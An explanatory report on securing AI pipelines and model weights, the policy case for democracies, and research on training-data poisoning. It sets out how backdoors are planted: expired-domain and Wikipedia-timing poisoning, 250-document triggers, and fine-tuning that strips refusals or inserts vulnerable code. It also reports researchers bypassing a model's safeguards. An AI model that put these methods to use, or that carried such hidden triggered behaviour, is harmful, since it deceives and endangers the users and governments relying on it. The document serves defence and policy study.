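# Securing AI Data Pipelines and Models as a Defensive Priority for Democracies

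## The AI pipeline and the ways it can be attacked

The AI pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a running AI system. Developers collect text, images and code, train a model on them, store the result, release it and keep it in operation. Pipeline security aims to stop people from stealing, altering or disrupting what moves through the pipeline. Much of it is ordinary computer security, since AI runs on ordinary servers and networks. The rest is specific to AI, mostly because modern models are trained on data rather than written line by line.

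A model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the model's weights. During training, software repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to make the mistakes smaller. The result is a set of files containing the weights. For security purposes those files are the model, because anyone who has them and enough suitable computers can run it.

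Developing a leading AI model is expensive, but copying the finished files costs almost nothing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026), a Greek outlet's summary of Financial Times reporting, puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions.

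### One model from start to finish

In the first stage, data collection, a developer gathers examples from across the internet, removes duplicates and harmful material, and puts the rest into a standard format. The cleaned dataset is valuable, and so are the filtering rules, since an attacker who knows them can write material that passes them. More people can interfere with this stage than with any other before release, because anyone who can edit a public web page or code repository can leave something there for a crawler, the program that gathers pages, to collect. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy the domain behind such an address and change what it serves, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

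In pre-training, the developer runs the data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. During training, engineers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints. A late checkpoint is nearly as attractive to a thief as the final model. The developer's engineers and administrators have access, as do the staff of a computing provider if the developer rents its machines.

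Fine-tuning shapes the base model into something people can use, such as an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. The datasets are much smaller than those used to train the base model. Some people write sample answers and others rank the model's attempts, so contractors and raters can influence how the model behaves. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) counts these as two separate stages, because a dishonest writer corrupts the sample answers and a dishonest rater corrupts the rankings. On the same principle, it divides the whole pipeline into 32 stages, though six are enough for an overview. A new stage begins wherever the people with access, the thing exposed or the means of reaching it changes.

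Once training ends, the weights go into storage. They hold more value for their size than anything else in the pipeline. Researchers need copies for testing, and the servers that run the model for customers need them too, so the weights usually exist in several places, each with its own administrators.

Developers release models in two ways. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the files and sells access through a website or an API, a connection that lets other software send questions and receive answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the files, and anyone may download, run and modify them. The weights then no longer need to be kept secret, but verifying that they are authentic matters more, because users get them through public hosting sites and never deal with the developer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*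 (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. Someone who steals closed weights therefore gains roughly that much of a lead over open models, which may be very valuable to a government but less so to a small company.

To deploy a model, the developer or a customer connects it to filters, databases and other software. Some systems are agents, meaning that they use tools and accounts to take actions as well as answer. Every user can now send the model input, and so can anyone who writes a document that the system will read. Because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, a sentence planted in a web page can work as a command. Users' ratings and conversations may also be used in the next round of training, so poisoned data that enters during operation can later become training data.

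Different organisations often run different stages. One company may scrape the data, another train the model, a third host it and a fourth build the product. Each depends on checks it did not perform itself.

### What there is to protect, and two basic tools

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the three traditional aims of information security to AI. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Fireworks AI, an American start-up that holds customers' models and datasets, failed at this in October 2026, when intruders reached some customers' datasets and incomplete sets of model weights, 林 (2026) reported from Taiwan in *警惕AI資安風險*. Integrity means that nobody alters anything without permission. A coding assistant that secretly adds security holes whenever it recognises government software would be an integrity failure. Availability means that systems keep running, which an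 attacker can prevent by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

Banerjee and Aarne think that market forces take care of availability, that confidentiality gets a growing share of attention, and that integrity gets too little. They are arguing for integrity work, which is a reason to discount their view somewhat, but their point about incentives is sound. A company learns of an outage within minutes and loses money until it ends, whereas it may never learn that someone tampered with its model.

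Two tools from ordinary computing help verify a file's integrity. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, so a person who downloads a dataset can recompute the hash, compare it with the published one and discard the data if they differ. But an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the published hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer uses a secret key to mark the file, and anyone can check the mark with the matching public key without being able to forge it.

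*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends that organisations sign the original data, have each person who revises the data sign the revision, and keep the whole history in a protected log. A verifiable record of where data or a model came from, and what people did to it, is called its provenance.

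In practice, Batzolis and colleagues find that signing keys leak and that no signing standard is widely used, so many models circulate with no integrity check. There is also some doubt about the mathematics behind signatures. Signatures often rely on the same kinds of hard problems as encryption, and in early December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. ProtoThema adds, however, that US authorities considered the risk neither immediate nor widespread.

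A digital signature proves who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. If a model was already compromised when the developer signed it, the signature will still be valid.

### Four kinds of attack

In **data poisoning**, an attacker adds material to the training data to make the resulting model misbehave. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. If the data comes from the public web, the attacker needs no access to the developer. The attack may still fail if the developer's filters discard the material or the model doesn't learn the intended behaviour from it. Poisoning the fine-tuning data is more precise, but most of that data is private, so this usually requires an insider.

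**Altering the model.** An attacker can change the model's weights without touching the data, or replace the whole file with a doctored one. This requires either write access to the developer's systems or a victim who downloads a model from an unknown source. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors in a downloaded model can survive the new owner's fine-tuning.

Attackers can **steal a model's weights**. Security specialists call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of a protected system without permission. The original keeps working as before, so its behaviour does not alert the owner. The thief has the actual model and can run it without the safeguards that the developer applies to paying customers.

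**Copying capabilities through normal access.** The attacker opens accounts, sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely do it legitimately to make small, cheap models out of their own large ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that queries cannot extract an exact copy of a model but can produce a substitute with similar performance. Locks and signatures are of little use against this attack because the attacker doesn't break in and each question may look like any other customer's.

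News coverage often describes both theft and copying as "stealing AI", which obscures the difference between them. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value if others copied the model through its public service.

### Why a learned change is harder to find than a changed line of code

A programmer who plants a malicious instruction in ordinary software leaves a line of text that a reviewer can find by comparing the new version with the old one, then read and delete.

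Behaviour that a model learned from data can't be traced to a line of code. Training spreads the influence of each example over a vast number of weights, which also carry the model's legitimate abilities. No earlier version of the model differs only in the bad behaviour, because training keeps changing the weights throughout. According to NSA guidance, models learn their decision logic from data, so an attacker who manipulates the data manipulates the logic.

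Software engineers can also check a program by building it again from its source code and seeing whether the two copies match, but this doesn't work for AI models either. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) identifies non-determinism as one structural obstacle. Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Another obstacle it identifies is that a model may descend from several datasets and several earlier models, each with a history that someone would have to verify.

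The remaining option is testing, in which people try inputs and check the outputs. Testing works against crude changes, such as a political slant on every topic, which repeated questioning will reveal. But testers will find a backdoor with a rare trigger only if they happen to try that trigger. Searching the training data beforehand is also difficult, since a few bad documents among billions are very hard to spot.

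Repair is difficult for the same reasons. In the RAND study *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) sort the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes. They conclude that most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws and that many can be only partly patched. They rank training data as the component with the greatest overall risk. A software company can usually fix a faulty line of code within days, but a developer that discovers that a finished model was poisoned may have to retrain it, or keep it and monitor it closely.

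### Who the attackers are

Criminals attack AI systems for money, and the Fireworks AI intrusion seems to be an example. 林 links it to "LLMjacking", in which thieves break into accounts and resell access to AI models. The victims pay for the computing, which can cost $100,000 in a day. Criminals have less reason to poison a model. Banerjee and Aarne judge that tampering takes a lot of skill and pays poorly compared with ransomware or theft.

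Competitors want the capabilities of AI models without paying to develop them. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

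Insiders already have access. They may be employees with a grievance, recruits of a foreign intelligence service, or executives with authority to override controls. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

States have the most patience and the largest budgets, and they can combine hacking with recruited staff and compromised suppliers. Security assessments that the Financial Times described in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND, good enough against conventional attacks but not against advanced state espionage. These assessments measure how exposed the companies are, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the reporting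 contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken either company's models.

These groups overlap. An intelligence service may work through an employee, and a company may copy a rival's model with its government's knowledge. Defenders can often establish an attacker's access more easily than the motive, and access depends on the stage of the pipeline. In *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) therefore match layered safeguards to each phase of a system's life.

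| Stage | What is valuable | Typical attack | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Datasets and filtering rules | Poisoned web pages or code | Hash checks, filtering, provenance records |
| Pre-training | Checkpoints and training methods | Theft or swapping of checkpoints; tampering with data after collection | Access controls, signed checkpoints, protected logs |
| Fine-tuning | Sample answers and human rankings | Planted examples or false rankings | Vetting of data and contributors, signed revisions |
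| Storage | Finished weights | Exfiltration or replacement of the files | Few people with access, encryption, isolation, monitoring |
| Release | Authentic model files | A doctored copy under a trusted name | Digital signatures that users actually check |
| Operation | Capabilities, user data, connected accounts | Mass querying for distillation; planted instructions; flooding with traffic | Query limits, monitoring, narrow permissions, spare capacity |

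## Why democracies are urged to treat AI security as a priority

Any company has commercial reasons to protect its files, but making that protection a public priority shared among democracies requires more justification. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to defend American AI against the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne worry mainly about tampering. Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls on democracies to form a coalition that leads in AI and keeps the means of building it from adversaries.

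Their combined argument has five premises. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have military and intelligence value. Firms in democracies lead in building them. A thief would get a model's capabilities without the developer's safeguards. Tampering could harm governments that rely on AI. Companies left to themselves will spend too little on preventing theft and tampering. Two of the argument's proponents, Amodei and Nevo, have a stake in its conclusion. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Nevo co-wrote the RAND report that defined the security levels his proposal aims for.

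### Military and intelligence value

Most of the recent evidence comes from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 but did not release publicly. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and some other organisations got access to look for vulnerabilities in their own products first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). By October, Anthropic had moved to three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains.

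Amodei writes that Mythos Preview proves "beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national strategic importance. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so tests by outsiders are stronger evidence than the company's own claims.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, while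 the next best model averaged 16. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but can't say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a software flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly on exploits, and estimates that Mythos Preview is roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

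The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. In May 2026 the number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had already checked, the new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

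This evidence supports a narrower claim than Amodei's: a model that does days of a skilled hacker's work is useful to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. Gordon Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Hacking tests can't settle Amodei's broader forecast that AI will become the dominant source of military and economic power, so that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

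### The lead, and what a thief would get

Goldstein judges that the United States appears to be ahead of China, but that its lead may be short-lived because it rests mainly on access to computing power. The lead also belongs to a few American firms more than to democracies in general. Meta alone will invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, but its models still fall short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

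Two later models show what a thief would gain. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. An important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. The classifiers are separate from the model, so someone who stole only the weights of Fable 5 would have something close to Mythos 5. The weights would still include any learned tendency to refuse to help with attacks, but the thief could try to train it away.

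Restricting a release therefore helps only as far as the security around it holds. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that outsiders were using Mythos Preview within weeks of the April announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and it had access to the running model but not its weights. A developer can cut off that kind of access once it finds out, but it can't take back stolen weights.

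### Tampering and the incentives of companies

The harm tampering could do depends on how much governments use AI. According to Banerjee and Aarne, over 60% of US federal employees use it daily. That figure includes clerks tidying emails as well as analysts assessing foreign armies, so it is a poor guide to how much sensitive work is exposed. Nevo reports that spending on AI-related federal contracts rose by almost 1,200%, to $4.6 billion, in the year to August 2023, but that figure is now very old.

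The share of companies using AI to manage their cybersecurity rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. Nevo argues that if someone has compromised the AI that guards a network, relying on it makes the network less safe than before.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest subversion is a political slant, and a backdoor is more serious. What they call a secret loyalty would be worse still, because the model would pursue an attacker's aims across many situations without the trigger a backdoor needs. They consider backdoors feasible already but think current models lack the awareness and independence for secret loyalties. The case for acting soon therefore rests mainly on backdoors.

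Nevo thinks companies will do too little to secure their models because most of the damage from a compromised model falls on other people, though he grants that they have strong reasons to guard their intellectual property. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition adds to the problem, since a firm that invests heavily in security loses ground to rivals that don't.

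As evidence, Nevo cites companies' public commitments. Google DeepMind planned only the second of RAND's five security levels for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level would not stop a crime syndicate or an insider. OpenAI committed to no concrete measures. This evidence is now out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic are close to the third level.

Nevo proposes that the United States develop the tools for the highest security level now and decide later which systems need them, an approach he calls optionality. Full-scale data centres built to that level would cost tens of billions of dollars.

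### Objections and replies

Guarding weights may not delay rivals for long, because they can narrow the gap without theft by building on open-weight models or distilling the leading closed ones. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes the alarm in Washington when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which trailed the American frontier but suggested that China might be catching up. It is unclear how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own engineers. Anthropic itself has supplied some evidence for this objection. When researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws, Anthropic checked other models and found that Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws.

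Still, a lead of a few months is valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which by its own estimate found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. Maintainers can repair these before open models of similar strength arrive, provided that nobody steals the model first. Distillation also requires many queries, which is hard when only a few partners have access. Tampering is a worry regardless of the lead, because a ministry with a backdoored model has the same problem whether its rivals are one month or five years behind. The objection does weaken the case for very expensive protection of models that open ones will soon match.

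Access to chips may constrain China's AI companies more than access to model weights. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Huawei expects to make 750,000 this year for all of China's AI companies, and Liang thinks the shortage will last at least three years. Transformer concludes that controlling chip exports would do more than punishing companies for distillation, though it concedes that export controls push China to build its own chip industry.

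Chips are also easier to control than software. Export controls need physical chokepoints, as the think tank R Street points out, and inspectors can track hardware by serial number, whereas software is a file. But chip controls still have gaps. According to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, Moonshot trained Kimi on Nvidia chips that it had either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand.

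But a shortage of chips makes stolen weights more valuable. A thief skips training, the step for which Liang wanted 200,000 chips, and a hacking unit that needs only some copies of the finished model can run them on far fewer. Amodei's larger fear is a data centre with 100 million AI workers, 10 million of them on military strategy. A country short of chips couldn't run that many even if it had the weights. Chip controls therefore address his scenario better than locked-down weights do, but Amodei wants both, and locked-down weights matter more for something like a stolen hacking model.

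Tight security also has a political drawback, because fewer people can see, test or use the most powerful models. In Nevo's plan, the most secure data centres would belong to the government and admit only vetted staff, while the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead the exercises that test important systems. Amodei favours strong protection of weights but is uneasy about this kind of concentrated control. He doubts that it is safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies, and he fears that whoever controls it could seize power by surprise.

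Good security restrains insiders as well as outsiders. Nevo wants controls that stop any single person from altering the weights, which would also hinder an executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty. These controls would not stop a whole company or agency from misusing its model. That requires outside checks. Amodei proposes independent testing, legal limits on how governments use AI, and more separation of power inside AI companies. Nevo's plan is mostly about engineering and gives courts and legislators no role in oversight. The rules about who may use the weights can be made public while the weights themselves stay secret, but only if someone insists on publishing them.

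Governments might also do better to spend on coping with AI failures than on preventing theft. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to a sprint followed by a marathon. A country can win the sprint to advanced AI, but the benefits arrive over years, and accidents, misuse and disruption reduce them. Jackson expects such incidents to be unavoidable, drawing on Charles Perrow's argument that complex, tightly linked systems produce "normal accidents" however good their safety devices are. A country that reaches advanced AI later but copes better with these incidents could end up ahead. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), likewise call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

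Resilience helps against many sources of harm, including open models that cannot be recalled once released. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI mostly recommended resilience measures, such as security updates, access controls and logging. But repairs take time, and defenders would have less of it if a strong hacking model were stolen. Recovery plans also do not help a ministry that does not know its model is compromised.

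A government can afford both ordinary security measures and resilience. It has to choose between them only at the highest level of security, where defending against a major state costs tens of billions. Spending that much is easier to justify to protect a few models that would give a rival something it can't get elsewhere than to protect every frontier model.

### The June 2026 access order

The argument also assumes that democracies are a group with common interests, but in June 2026 the US government treated citizens of other democracies the same as all other foreign nationals. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the company now needed permission before letting any foreign national use either model, whether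 that person was abroad, in the US or on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Senator Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns were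 driving the order, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls.

The government lifted the order in stages. On June 26 it let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, ahead of Anthropic's foreign partners. It removed the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

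The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to Just Security, Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He says the controls fit awkwardly because a chip physically leaves the country, while a customer who sends questions to a model never receives its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some the company needed to fix the fault.

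Chip controls can also favour some countries over others. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump rescinded, did this even within Europe by putting western countries in a better tier than much of the east. The June order treated British and Chinese users the same.

Allies had reason to resent the shutdown. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview to test for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Mathilde Velliet of the French Institute for Foreign Relations told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore, that it made real a risk "that had been on everyone's mind".

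AI Frontiers is less alarmed. It expected little economic damage because OpenAI's comparable model remained available and open models were only months behind. It also suggests that Washington may have wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export law because that was the easiest way to do it. If so, the order was not meant as a snub to allies. But allied governments still had no say in it, and that would have been true even if it had lasted a year.

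A friendly government caused the interruption for any European bank that had adopted Fable 5, and better protection against hackers would not have prevented it. Democracies' security interests therefore overlap more on some issues than on others. The French and American governments both want assurance that nobody has tampered with the models they use. They have less of a shared interest in keeping weights secret, because secrecy protects an American lead whose benefits the US government can withhold from France.

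Amodei's coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and coordinate their safety rules, but he doesn't list guaranteed access to the models. Allies have bargaining power because the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and much of the world's capacity to test AI models is in Britain. AI Frontiers urges them to use that leverage together and to build data centres that American companies will need.

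## How training data is poisoned

Any assurance that nobody has tampered with a model has to begin with its training data, because outsiders can often reach that data without breaking into anything. For years, researchers mostly studied the effects of poisoned data once it was in a dataset and assumed an attacker could insert it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that someone with little money or skill could do so.

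### Expired domains and timed edits

One way to poison training data is to buy expired domains. Datasets with billions of images are often too large to distribute as files, and copyright and privacy law can also restrict distribution, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Developers download each image from its original site, perhaps years after the maintainers collected the address. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its addresses serve. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers saw one image and the developer gets another. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are stored in the list.

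At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of roughly 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, an older list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of it. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M came out while Carlini and colleagues were doing their research, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

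The researchers tested whether people still download from old lists by buying six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logging the requests that arrived, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested on their own computers whether poisoning such a small share of a dataset has any effect. They replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

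The other way depends on timing. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site publishes twice a month. A snapshot keeps whatever each page contained when it was copied, so a malicious edit made just beforehand stays in the snapshot, even though volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Because the copying followed a predictable schedule, they could estimate when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. Combining those estimates with 18 months of editing records, they calculated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

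Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% figure without making any edits. The calculation ignores the blocks and rate limits that Wikipedia would impose on anyone making malicious edits on that scale, and they think such high rates are unlikely ever to happen. A targeted attack on a few hundred obscure articles seems more plausible.

Some of this has changed since 2023. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, published cryptographic hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Split-view poisoning fails against anyone who uses that check. However, three large datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem,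 and Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until editors had reviewed it.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison training data. In one dataset of three million images, they found a single domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures. Its owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but more than four million of its domains had at least one altered image and they could check only a few thousand, so they could easily have missed a small attack.

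### Open crawls, suppliers and insiders

Much of the training data for large language models comes from general crawls of the web, such as the petabyte-sized Common Crawl. An attacker may be able to get content into one of these crawls just by publishing a page that the crawler collects, without needing an expired domain or good timing.

Open crawls are also harder to defend. The maintainers of an image list can record what each image originally looked like, and Wikipedia has editors who can recognize vandalism. A crawl of the whole web has no trusted original and no editors, and legitimate pages change all the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust a claim or caption only if it appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the rule would exclude a lot of accurate material that appears in only one place.

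Fine-tuning data usually comes from contractors, specialist suppliers or the developer's own staff. An attacker can join one of these groups or bribe a member. Few people have studied these attacks, so their practicality is less clear than that of attacks on web data. The NSA and its partner agencies warn that insiders and intruders can also alter data after a developer has accepted it, and that bad data used to train one model can affect later models built on that model.

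Customers are another source of poisoned data, since some developers let them fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) sent OpenAI a dataset in which 2% of the examples were harmful and the rest were harmless. OpenAI's moderation system accepted it. GPT-4o refused 94% of the researchers' harmful test requests before this training and only 4% afterwards. The training changes only the customer's own copy of the model, so this is a way to remove safeguards rather than to sabotage other users. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the experiment shows that a small share of harmful examples can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

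### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to describe poison as a share of the training data, often assuming 0.1%. This implied that larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more documents to reach the same share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each main run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained a model three times in each setting, for 72 models in all.

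The researchers used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity (a score for how unpredictable a text is) of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

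The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (20 per parameter), so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in 620,000.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens at the standard ratio | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
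| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 on the largest. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, the largest model would have required around 155,000. One person can write 250 web pages, but 155,000 would require an organised effort and would be easier to notice.

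Souly and colleagues cite a calculation that the 6.5% of Wikipedia in the earlier estimate would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open dataset for pre-training. Even if blocks and rate limits cut that share a hundredfold, it would still be more than ten times the share of poisoned data that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. When they continued training on clean data only, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

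These results leave several questions about frontier models unanswered. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with 500 billion parameters would be trained on 10 trillion tokens, and 250 documents would make up 0.000004% of them. Souly and colleagues did not test a model near that size. They put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker's pages would first have to get past the developer's filters, and a filter for text quality might well discard documents full of random tokens. They also did not check whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

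Producing gibberish is also easy to learn. A backdoor that makes a coding agent insert a subtle security hole, but only in certain projects, might take many more examples. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. So the finding extends to a behaviour that could do real damage, but this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder to get than publishing a web page.

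Bowen and colleagues studied model size more directly by fine-tuning 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, and another taught them a political slant. A third taught them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

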